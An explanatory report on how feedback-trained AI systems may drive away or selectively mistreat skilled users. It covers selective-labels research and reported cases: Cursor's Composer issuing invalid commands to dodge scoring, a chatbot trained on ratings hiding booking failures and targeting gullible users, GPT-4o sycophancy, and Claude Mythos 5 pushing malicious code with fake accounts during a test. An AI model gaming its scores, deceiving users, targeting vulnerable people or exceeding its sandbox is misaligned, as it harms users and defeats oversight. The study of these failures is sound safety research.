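Many companies do reward retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a recommender that predicts whether people will come back to items they have saved. It improved long-term retention in an experiment on 24 million users. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a ranking method, tested on the job site Wantedly Visit, that gives a boost to users at risk of leaving. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) models a system that tries to maximise the number of items each user likes, so it has to weigh what it could learn from a risky recommendation against the chance of losing the user.

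However, rewarding retention gives a small group only limited protection. Losing the 20 skilled users in the chatbot example lowers retention by 2 percentage points and the error rate by 0.78 points. If the company's score combines the two, driving these users away raises the score whenever a point of error counts more than about 2.6 times as much as a point of retention.

A system trained to look ahead can also learn to change its users instead of losing them. In simulations reported in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), a recommender trained on long-term engagement scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one trained only on immediate engagement. But it did worse on measures designed to detect unwanted changes in users' preferences. A chatbot could similarly lower its error rate by teaching skilled users to stop asking difficult questions.

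### Evidence from deployed systems

Nobody has publicly documented a deployed system that learned by itself to exclude skilled users. The closest case is a system that learned to exclude difficult tasks from its score.

Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its coding model Composer on how people respond to it, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways the model learned to avoid bad scores. Composer often issues commands, for example to open a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which the command was invalid. Composer learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task, so that the failure didn't count. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions,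 because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the scoring again.

Composer's broken commands met most of the conditions for learned exclusion. The score covered only the cases that remained, the model could affect which ones those were, and it had some indication of when it would fail. But a broken command removed the case from the score immediately. To learn to drive a user away, Composer would have to connect its behaviour with an improvement that might take days to appear. Jackson and colleagues report that it usually gets feedback within an hour, and they expect feedback to take longer as the model takes on longer tasks.

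Cursor's count of dissatisfied follow-up messages could also fall if critical users left. In a live test, a newer version of Composer received 3.13 per cent fewer of these messages. Its edits also lasted slightly better, which suggests a real improvement, but Cursor's account includes no figures on who stopped using the product.

Silent departures could more directly improve the score of Fin, a customer service chatbot. Its maker, Intercom, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer says the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Someone who gives up in frustration can therefore count as a success. VentureBeat reported that Intercom trained Fin's model by reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes, but not whether those included customers who left silently. If they did, the training could have rewarded answers that made persistent customers give up, though there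 is no evidence that it had this effect. The model was soon answering almost all of Fin's English chats and emails, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*. For a later version, Intercom reported an 8.6 per cent rise in confirmed resolutions, which exclude customers who leave without saying whether the answer helped.

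## What a model stops learning once skilled users are gone

When a skilled user leaves, the company stops hearing about the errors she would have found. Lenders have a simpler version of this problem. A bank eventually learns whether the borrowers it approved repaid their loans, so it can adjust its scoring when someone defaults. But when it turns down an applicant who would have repaid, nothing in its records reveals the mistake.

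Data like the bank's have selective labels, meaning the true outcome (the label) is known only for cases the system accepted. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and notes that medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test for a disease to only some patients, so a study of those patients can misjudge how well a cheaper test works on everybody else.

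A lender can measure what it is missing by making some loans it would normally refuse. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), the German lender Kreditech had data on 59,593 applications, including 1,967 from people who got loans without being scored. Those people defaulted 1.7 times as often as applicants accepted through scoring. Kreditech accepted about 69 per cent of the applicants it scored. If the unscored borrowers were typical of all applicants, the rejected applicants would have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as the accepted ones. The scoring was therefore useful, but it still turned away many good borrowers. For example, if 10 per cent of accepted borrowers defaulted, about two-thirds of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

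An AI company knows even less about a skilled user it loses than a bank knows about an applicant it rejects. The bank still has the applicant's form, with his income and credit history, and can compare him with people it accepted. The AI company has at most the user's old conversations, and can't see what she would have asked if she had stayed.

### Retraining on the people who remain

Many companies keep their models up to date by retraining them repeatedly. In each round, they deploy a model, collect data from the people it serves, and fit a new model to those data. If people don't react too strongly to each new model, this process approaches a stable model in the sense described earlier. Each round reduces the distance to the stable model by at least a fixed factor. If the factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of what it was.

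That result assumes the company sees everyone's outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining can otherwise go as wrong as the model's range of settings allows. Their example has two groups of applicants, who could be urban (10 per cent) and rural (90 per cent). Everyone in both groups would repay. The model has one parameter, θ, and estimates the chance of repayment as

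σ(θ) for urban applicants and σ(−θ) for rural applicants, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The lender accepts anyone whose estimated chance is at least one half. θ can't be negative, and it has a maximum, say 5.

This model can't predict that everybody will repay, because raising its estimate for one group lowers its estimate for the other. As most applicants are rural, it does best with θ at 0, where it gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of repaying and the lender accepts them all. But if θ starts slightly above 0, rural applicants get just under 50 per cent, so the lender rejects them and gets repayment data only from urban applicants, who all repay. The next model fits these data best by making its estimate for urban applicants as high as possible, so θ jumps to 5 in one round of retraining and stays there.

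At that point the model gives rural applicants a 0.7 per cent chance of repaying. The usual measure of error for such a model is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The average log loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.007 among accepted applicants, so the model would look nearly perfect to the lender, but it has risen from 0.69 to 4.5 among all applicants.

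Valdrighi and colleagues designed the example to show that a gap this large is possible, so it doesn't indicate how large the gap usually is. But the gap doesn't depend on applicants changing their behaviour, and collecting more data from accepted applicants would not help.

### Assuming the worst about missing outcomes

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that also trains the model on rejected applicants, using a pessimistic assumption about them. The lender sets a lower limit, l, and an upper limit, u, on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying. If it knows nothing, these are 0 and 1. The expected loss on an applicant changes in a straight line as his chance of repaying changes, so the worst case is always at one of the limits. For rejected applicants, the method minimises a smoothed version of this worst case,

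ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)),

where ℓ₀ is the loss if the applicant would default and Δ is how much greater the loss is if he would repay. Accepted applicants keep their ordinary loss.

In the example, limits of 0 and 1 reduce the damage from missing outcomes. Retraining gives a θ of about 0.105 instead of 5, and the estimate for rural applicants is 47 per cent, close to the best model's 50. But 47 per cent is below the lender's cutoff, so the lender still rejects them all, gets no outcomes for them, and never discovers that they would have repaid.

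Valdrighi and colleagues prove that their method stays within a certain distance of the stable model, although it may never converge. The distance is smaller when the lender rejects fewer people and when the limits are closer together. This bound can be very loose. In the example, it allows a gap of about 135 after one round, even though θ can't exceed 5 and the actual gap is 0.105.

The lender can narrow the limits if it knows how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants. Suppose accepted applicants with a certain record repay 80 per cent of the time, and the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between records. A rejected applicant one unit away must then have a chance of repaying between 65 and 95 per cent.

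The researchers tested this in a simulation that drew on real credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Their method's final model was a distance of 0.212 from the one a lender would have reached with everyone's outcomes. The two models had about the same loss, and every alternative the researchers tried ended farther away. Adding data from earlier rounds hardly helped, presumably because the lender had rejected similar people in those rounds too.

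The main result assumes the lender knows how quickly repayment chances change, which it can't work out from accepted applicants alone. When the researchers estimated this from 2,000 applicants accepted at random, their estimate was nearly twice the true value. The final distance rose to 0.363, but the loss rose by only 0.001, so a small random sample was enough for the method to work fairly well in this simulation.

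An AI company can't apply the method directly to questions it has never seen. It could still avoid treating a lack of complaints about a subject as evidence that the model's answers are right, but only if it knew which subjects the departed users had checked.

### Learners that never check their refusals

A greedy learner accepts a case whenever its best estimate is above the cutoff, then updates on the outcomes of the cases it accepted. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) prove in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that such a learner may never correct a mistaken refusal, even if it starts with a random sample of all cases.

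In their proof, a tenth of cases have features that no other case shares, so the learner can learn about this group only from its members. Suppose the group's true average is 0.1 above the cutoff, making it only just worth accepting. If the starting sample includes 100 members and individual results have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated average will typically be off by about 0.1 and has a 16 per cent chance of falling below the cutoff. If it does, the learner refuses the whole group and receives no further evidence about it. A learner that overestimates a group corrects its mistake, because it accepts the group's members and sees their results.

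Each wrong refusal causes only a small loss in this example, but the total keeps growing for as long as the learner is in use. Jiang and colleagues' alternative adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate, so it accepts some cases that a greedy learner would refuse. The margin shrinks as the learner sees more cases of the same kind.

They compared the two on ten datasets, with two types of model and several cutoffs. At the two cutoffs in their main results, the learner with the margin had a lower total loss in 37 of 40 comparisons. The benefit varied widely. In one test on customers who cancel a service, the loss fell from 47.0 to 14.9, while in one test on bank marketing it barely changed. For each test, the researchers used the margin size that performed best, which a company couldn't know in advance.

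Greedy learning is sometimes good enough. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study of spam filters in which greedy learning did better than accepting some messages at random. But *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that, in the class of problems it considers, greedy learning succeeds only when the problem is so easy that any reasonable method would.

### Interviewing uncertain applicants

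Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a similar idea on 88,666 job applications to a large American company. Recruiters there rejected 95 per cent of applicants after reading their résumés, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire. The company never found out how the rejected applicants would have done.

The researchers trained two models on applicants from 2016 and 2017 whom the company had interviewed. One, the greedy model, chose the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The other, the exploring model, added a bonus to that estimate for applicants unlike those in its data. Both then worked through applications from January 2018 to April 2019, choosing as many people as the recruiters had and retraining after every 100 applicants.

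| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated hire rate | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Greedy model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The hire rates for the models are estimates, because many of the people they selected were never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred the missing outcomes from similar applicants who were interviewed. This would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data didn't record. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and strict recruiters' picks were no more likely to be hired than lenient recruiters' picks. This suggests that recruiters had little useful information that the data lacked.

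The exploring model clearly did better than the recruiters, but the greedy model did slightly better still, although the two models' estimated hire rates were almost the same by the end. The results on real applications therefore provide no evidence that exploring improves on greedy learning. The experiment also limited what exploring could achieve, because a model could learn only from applicants the recruiters had also interviewed. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it got results for only those five.

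Exploring did better than greedy learning in a simulation where one group of applicants steadily improved during 2018 until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring model detected the change much sooner, and its advantage was greatest for groups that the greedy model rarely chose. A chatbot's situation is closer to this simulation than to the real hiring data because every retraining can introduce new errors, so a company that found its chatbot's tax answers sound last year can't assume that they still are.

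Accepting uncertain cases can lead to losses. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) describes a method that explores every group while limiting the share of accepted cases that turn out badly. In tests on income and credit data, it found more good cases in every group, with a small drop in overall performance. An AI company could similarly keep serving users whose complaints it can't yet evaluate, up to a fixed limit on staff time.

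### Why losing skilled users is worse than losing random ones

The chatbot in the earlier example has 980 ordinary users and 20 skilled ones. Suppose each user has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a common error in a given week. The chatbot also makes a rare error that only skilled users recognise, and each of them has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it that week. The table shows the average number of reports a week.

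| Who leaves | Common error | Rare error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1 |
| 20 users at random | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| 500 users at random | 5 | 0.5 |
| The 20 skilled users | 9.8 | 0 |

If half its users left at random, the company would still hear about the rare error every two weeks on average. Losing just the 20 skilled users would end reports of that error but barely change the total number.

The company's loss also depends on how much skilled users' reports overlap. If k users would report an error and each has a chance q of leaving, independently of the others, the chance that nobody is left to report it is q^k. When q is one half, this is about 0.1 per cent for an error that ten people would report and 50 per cent for an error that only one would. Specialists' reports are likely to overlap little, since a pharmacist and an accountant look for different mistakes. Reports from red-teamers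 who use the same published techniques may overlap a lot.

However, users often do not leave independently of one another. If a chatbot stops giving sources, everyone who checks them may leave at once. An error that ten of those people would have reported is then no more likely to be reported than one that only a single person would have caught.

Companies can correct some gaps in their data by reweighting. If half the accountants have left, the company can count each remaining accountant's reports twice. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates from selective labels under two assumptions that reweighting also requires here. The first is that the people who remain resemble those who left, once the company accounts for everything in its records. This would fail if the most careful accountants left first. The second is that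 every kind of person has some chance of remaining, because the company has no accountants' reports to reweight if all the accountants have left.

The second assumption helps explain why reweighting worked in one of these studies and failed in another. Li and colleagues' models chose only applicants who had some chance of an interview with the company. The simulated lender in Valdrighi and colleagues' experiment rejected everyone below its cutoff, and a method that relied on reweighting produced worse and worse models.

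Missing reports also affect how a company tests its next model. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) found that guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid improved credit scoring only modestly. Correcting how a lender evaluates its scoring was more promising, raising estimated profit by about 8 per cent when the lender used it to decide how many people to accept. Similarly, if an AI company builds its tests from errors that users have reported, a new model can pass them all while making mistakes that only the departed users would have recognised.

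### When internal tests can replace skilled users

A company can avoid much of this loss if it can find the same errors itself. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that missing outcomes are not a problem for a decision-maker with an accurate simulator. An AI company has something close to one, because it can put any question to its model without waiting for a user to ask.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between outcomes that exist but stay hidden and outcomes that never occur because of a rejection. A rejected loan applicant's repayment is the second kind, because he never gets a loan to repay. A chatbot's error is closer to the first kind, because an employee who asked the same question would get the same wrong answer. The company still needs a person or program to think of the question and recognise that the answer is wrong.

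How hard it is to replace what a model learned from skilled users depends on the subject. A company can generate thousands of programming tasks and run the resulting code to test it. It can have another model write questions about tax and check the answers against official guidance. When the right answer depends on professional experience that nobody has written down, the company may have to pay experts or keep the skilled users it has, perhaps by giving them access reserved for testers.

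*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) studies a learner that gets help of this kind. The learner sees the true outcome only for people it accepts, but a panel of human auditors reviews its decisions on everyone, including those it rejects, and reports unfair treatment. The auditors can't tell whether a rejected person would have succeeded, but a panel of experts reviewing a chatbot's answers could often tell whether an answer was right.

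Internal tests may also miss the errors that ordinary users miss. An automated tester trained on past user reports will tend to look for errors like those already reported. It could run millions of tests without including the question that an experienced pharmacist would ask.

A company can check how well its tests cover what skilled users find by taking, say, 100 errors that those users reported over the past year and counting how many its own tests had already found. If the tests had found 90, the company would miss about ten errors a year without those users, compared with about 90 if the tests had found only 10. Even the ten might include the most serious errors. The company has to make this comparison while it still has skilled users, because it needs their reports.

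## Language models that behave differently with different users

A model's errors can go uncorrected even if its skilled users stay. If it gives careful answers to experts and careless ones to everyone else, the experts will have little to report, and the other users won't recognise the bad answers as bad.

Suppose the chatbot in the earlier examples learns to take more care with its 20 skilled users, who then report errors in 5 per cent of their sessions instead of 40. The 980 ordinary users get the same answers as before. The measured error rate falls from 1.78 to 1.08 per cent, close to the 1.0 per cent it would reach if the skilled users left. A score that counts departures as failures would not discourage this change, because nobody has left. The earlier decomposition would even count the drop as learning rather than steering, because it comes from lower error rates rather than from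 a different mix of users.

This should also be easier to learn than exclusion. The model still needs some sign of who is skilled, but a careful answer can earn a better rating in the same conversation, so the model doesn't have to influence who stays or be rewarded for later effects. It must, however, be able to give the better answer. A chatbot that doesn't know the right dose of a drug can't give it to a pharmacist, though it could admit its uncertainty to her and bluff to a layperson.

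### Training a model on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reported an early experiment on this kind of selective behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that already had safety training, to please simulated users.

In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down, so 160 conversations would supply ten examples of each. They then adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely, and used the adjusted version in the next round.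 The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits the data that companies get free from the public, because users normally rate a single reply rather than compare two.

The conversations took place in four settings, which the researchers call environments. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 different openings for them.

| Environment | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
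|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as drink or steal | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking software fails | To hide the failure |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved properly, except in some of the advice conversations. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

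The booking environment is the most relevant to skilled users, because it concerns an error that the user can't see. The booking software always returned an error message to the chatbot, and users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot told them about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if it hadn't yet tried, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. A user who phoned the hotel would have discovered the lie, but the ratings came in before anyone could check. The researchers did not include a minority of users who could see the error message, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot would have learned to be honest with only those users.

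### Targeting 2 per cent of users

Williams and colleagues mixed two types of user in the therapy environment, where it was least realistic to assume that everyone would reward harmful replies. They call the first type "gameable", meaning that a chatbot can win good ratings from these users by harmful means. The other users gave good ratings to sound advice.

The two types of user differed in how the simulator rated replies and in their background notes, which the chatbot could read. The notes gave each user's name, age, occupation, history and character traits, much like the memory that some chatbots keep about their users. One gameable user, an IT manager trying to stop smoking, tended to follow suggestions without questioning them. The notes on a non-gameable user, a nurse who was spending too much on lottery tickets, described her as compassionate and keen to improve her medical knowledge.

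When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller percentages.

An example with invented ratings shows how little the chatbot's average rating would rise if it gave harmful advice only to gameable users. Suppose one user in fifty is gameable and rates a harmful reply 9 and a sound one 5, while the others rate a harmful reply 2 and a sound one 8. Sound advice for everybody would average 7.94, and harmful advice for everybody would average 2.14. Giving harmful advice only to the gameable users would produce the highest possible average, 8.02, but this is only 0.08 points above sound advice for everybody. A manager who watched the average would see nothing unusual, although one user in fifty was getting dangerous advice.

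### How much the model has to know about a user

Notes that describe someone as gullible nearly identify the target for the chatbot, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with subtler signals. This time, half of the users were gameable.

In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users owned a lucky red armband or red football boots, and the others owned blue items. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gullibility. The researchers suggest that mentioning gullibility may have made the chatbot more careful at first, so it took longer to learn that harmful replies were rewarded. A model could therefore identify skilled users by traits with no obvious link to skill. Accountants, for example, might mention clients, write in the mornings or paste in tables, and a model could learn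 to respond to any of these.

In another version, the chatbot had no notes and the users' messages gave only faint clues. It struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two. In the hardest version, both types of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could learn about them only from how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

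The mistakes in that last version are what one would expect from a system that is guessing. Let p be the chance that a user is gameable, g what a harmful reply gains if he is, and l what it loses if he isn't. The harmful reply pays on average when

p × g > (1 − p) × l.

If g and l are equal, p has to exceed one half. When half of all users are gameable, even the slightest clue that a user is gameable raises p above one half. When 2 per cent are, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. Williams and colleagues also expect the error rates to depend on how many users are gameable. The versions with faint clues or none therefore don't establish that a chatbot could find a 2 per cent minority without clear notes about them.

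A chatbot could get better ratings by behaving differently with users who seem skilled. Suppose that bluffing gets slightly better ratings than honesty from ordinary users, but that a skilled user who catches a bluff lowers the rating by nine times that gain. Bluffing then gets better ratings on average only if the chance that the user is skilled is below 10 per cent. If 2 per cent of users are skilled, honesty becomes the better choice when the chatbot sees a clue about 5.4 times as common among skilled users as among others. The more severely skilled users punish errors, the weaker the clue needed for the chatbot to treat them differently.

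### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using published collections of good and bad replies. This didn't help much, even when the safety examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. A plausible reason is that the chatbot can follow these general examples almost everywhere and still exploit the particular type of user whose ratings reward it.

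The second was to use another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried a generic instruction, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cutoff. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm but rarely eliminated it, and no version was clearly the best.

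The filtering failed for different reasons in different environments. In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking and advice, the judge often failed to recognise the harm. This happened in booking even though the researchers had shown the judge the software's error messages and told it that hiding an error from the user was deceptive.

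In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to catch. Cursor's Composer similarly avoided bad scores by asking questions when it should have been editing code. Both systems avoided situations that would have exposed their failures. The chatbot's behavior is the closest the experiment came to exclusion, but it discouraged a request from users in general rather than driving away particular users.

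### Why standard tests missed the change

The researchers then gave the trained chatbots three published tests. Two measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In one, the chatbots answered quiz questions, to see whether their answers changed when the user suggested an answer. In the other, they commented on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, to see whether their comments became kinder when the user claimed to like the work or to have written it. The third test measured how often the chatbots completed unfinished sentences offensively.

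Scores often hardly changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored the same as the original model. A quiz question with no background notes contains nothing to identify a gameable user, so the test never created the conditions in which the chatbot misbehaved. Even a test that sampled users at random would have had difficulty detecting the problem, because only about 20 in 1,000 conversations would involve gameable users, and bad behaviour in all of them would lower the overall score by only two percentage points.

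Adding safety training improved the chatbot's test scores without removing its harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, so a company that relied on the tests would have thought the chatbot safer than it was.

A judge model could recognise the blatant cases if it read conversations like those used in training. But only the company has those conversations, so an outside tester would have to guess which users to imitate. An expert who tests a selective chatbot under her own name may never see the answers it gives to other people, whereas a skilled bettor sees the same odds as everyone else until the bookmaker limits him.

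Reading the chatbot's reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either. Williams and colleagues asked a chatbot trained with 10 per cent gameable users to write out its thoughts before replying. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and only rarely wrote openly about exploiting them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of justifying what one already wants to do, and caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

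### What the experiment leaves open

All the users were simulated, and some of their circumstances were artificial. The booking software always failed, for example, which real software does not. In the advice environment, users who took the risky course had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They argue that the 2 per cent result makes realism less important, since a company's training could go wrong even if very few real people gave ratings like these. This is a persuasive argument that the behaviour can arise, but it doesn't show how often companies' models have learned it. Real ratings are also sparser and noisier than a simulator's, and a company wouldn't normally have such clear descriptions of each user's character.

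Llama-3-8B-Instruct was a small model even in 2024. The researchers got similar harmful behaviour from three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. With these models, they tested whether harmful behaviour emerged, not whether the larger ones could target a small minority of users. More capable models are probably better at inferring what a user is like, which would make targeting easier, but they may also have had more thorough safety training.

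The experiment demonstrates selective bad behaviour, but its design ruled out demonstrating the removal of skilled users. The researchers fixed the proportion of gameable users and drew fresh openings from the same supply in every round, so no reply could change who turned up next. They trained the chatbot on conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to ten, the training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not noticeably increase. The chatbot singled out the users least likely to object, and nobody in the simulation had any expertise. It was honest with 98 per cent of its users and harmful to the rest, which is in one sense the reverse of being careful with a few experts and careless with everyone else. Training on ratings could produce either pattern, but this experiment produced only the first.

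The researchers also compare users with the annotators whom companies hire to rate replies. A model generally has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Users reveal information about themselves as they type, so a model can exploit their individual weaknesses. Training on users' ratings is therefore riskier in this respect, and a chatbot's memory of past conversations adds to the risk.

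### User ratings and expert testers in the GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described a case in which ratings from ordinary users outweighed the doubts of expert testers. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

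OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The April update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had already concluded in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

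The warning signs before the release came from OpenAI's internal experts, who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them thought this one's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The tests OpenAI required before a release did not include one for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to rely on these results over the experts' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

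The average rating can easily rise even when skilled users' ratings fall sharply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new version raises the share of positive ratings by 2 percentage points among 980 ordinary users and lowers it by 50 points among 20 skilled ones. The overall share still rises by about 1 point. The skilled users' judgement is outweighed because there are so few of them, even if nobody meant to exclude them.

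OpenAI's testers were not excluded, since the company heard their doubts and people, rather than the model, decided to overrule them. The account therefore gives no evidence that GPT-4o learned to avoid its critics, and it does not show that the model singled out particular users. OpenAI reported that the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

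Sycophancy can hide errors from a company even if the chatbot doesn't single out skilled users. When an accountant tells a sycophantic chatbot that it has misstated a tax rule, it will probably apologise and agree with her. She may leave satisfied and give the conversation a good rating. The next user, who doesn't know the rule, gets the original mistake. The chatbot treats the two users differently only because one of them objected, but the effect on the company's records is much the same as if it had recognised her as an expert.

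After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when live comparisons look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should reward flattery less if people eventually regret the advice it led them to follow. But a company that measures long-term satisfaction only among the users who stay could also reward the model for driving critics away.

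### Answers that vary with apparent expertise

Researchers can look for selective care more directly by asking a model the same question with different descriptions of the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) did this with three leading models of the time in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, using questions with known answers and varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The models tended to be less accurate, or to refuse more often, when the description suggested that the user was less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States.

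This is closer than the therapy experiment to a chatbot that gives its best answers to people who could spot its errors. However, education is only a rough guide to skill at finding errors. A nurse without a degree may know more about a drug than a professor of history. The study also measured finished models, so it can't establish that training on ratings caused the difference. A model could have learned the pattern from human writing, in which experts usually get more precise answers than beginners. It might also have wrongly treated simpler answers as more helpful. Whatever the cause, experts who test such a model without hiding their expertise will tend to overestimate how well it serves everyone else.

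A model can also give users different answers without forming any impression of who they are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is. Skilled users may phrase their questions differently. Someone who has learned to ask neutrally what the maximum dose is could get a more honest answer than someone who states a figure and asks for reassurance. In that case, an ordinary user could get the expert's answer by copying the expert's wording, which would not work if the model were responding to the expert's occupation.

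### Models that recognise tests

Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use, but still listed awareness of testing as a limitation. An incident in July 2026 showed that a belief about being tested can also accompany worse behaviour. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts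 to press the maintainer to accept it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model writes that the situation is simulated. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

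Recognising a test and recognising a skilled user can both prevent testers from seeing how a model treats everyone else. But a model recognises a test by signs that the situation is artificial, and an accountant with a real tax question is in a real situation. More realistic tests would therefore not stop a model from giving her special treatment. Her ratings can also enter the model's training and reward it for that treatment, whereas a test's results affect the model only if the company trains on them. The signs of a test and of a skilled user can overlap when the user is a professional tester. In April 2026, AISI reported that OpenClaw, an AI agent it had confined to a closed environment, had worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of the agent's operators.

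## How AI companies' rules and account suspensions affect outside testers

An outside tester can study a model only while the company lets her use it. She agrees to terms that forbid some of the tests she wants to run, then asks the model for something it should refuse, to see whether it does. Software may flag or block the request. If she keeps trying, the company may suspend her account. She can appeal if the company has an appeals process.

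| Stage | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | People at the company |
| Flagging or blocking a request | A trained classifier, with a target and sensitivity that people chose |
| Suspending the account | Staff, software or both |
| Appeal or identity check | Staff, software or both |

Companies say little about how they divide the last two stages between people and automated systems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI described its enforcement for GPT-4 as "a mix of reviewers and automated systems". Every stage can work without a system that has learned to exclude people because excluding them raises its score.

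### What researchers reported in 2024

The paper has 23 authors, including AI testers and specialists in security and law. They compared the policies of seven companies and found that most prohibited common ways of finding faults, such as jailbreaking (wording a request so that a model does something its makers trained it to refuse). The table shows which companies gave testers some information or protection.

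| What the company provided | Companies |
|---|---|
| Details of how it enforces its rules | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Some justification for blocking a request | Google, Inflection |
| A way to appeal | Inflection, Midjourney, OpenAI |
| Legal protection for some research | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI |

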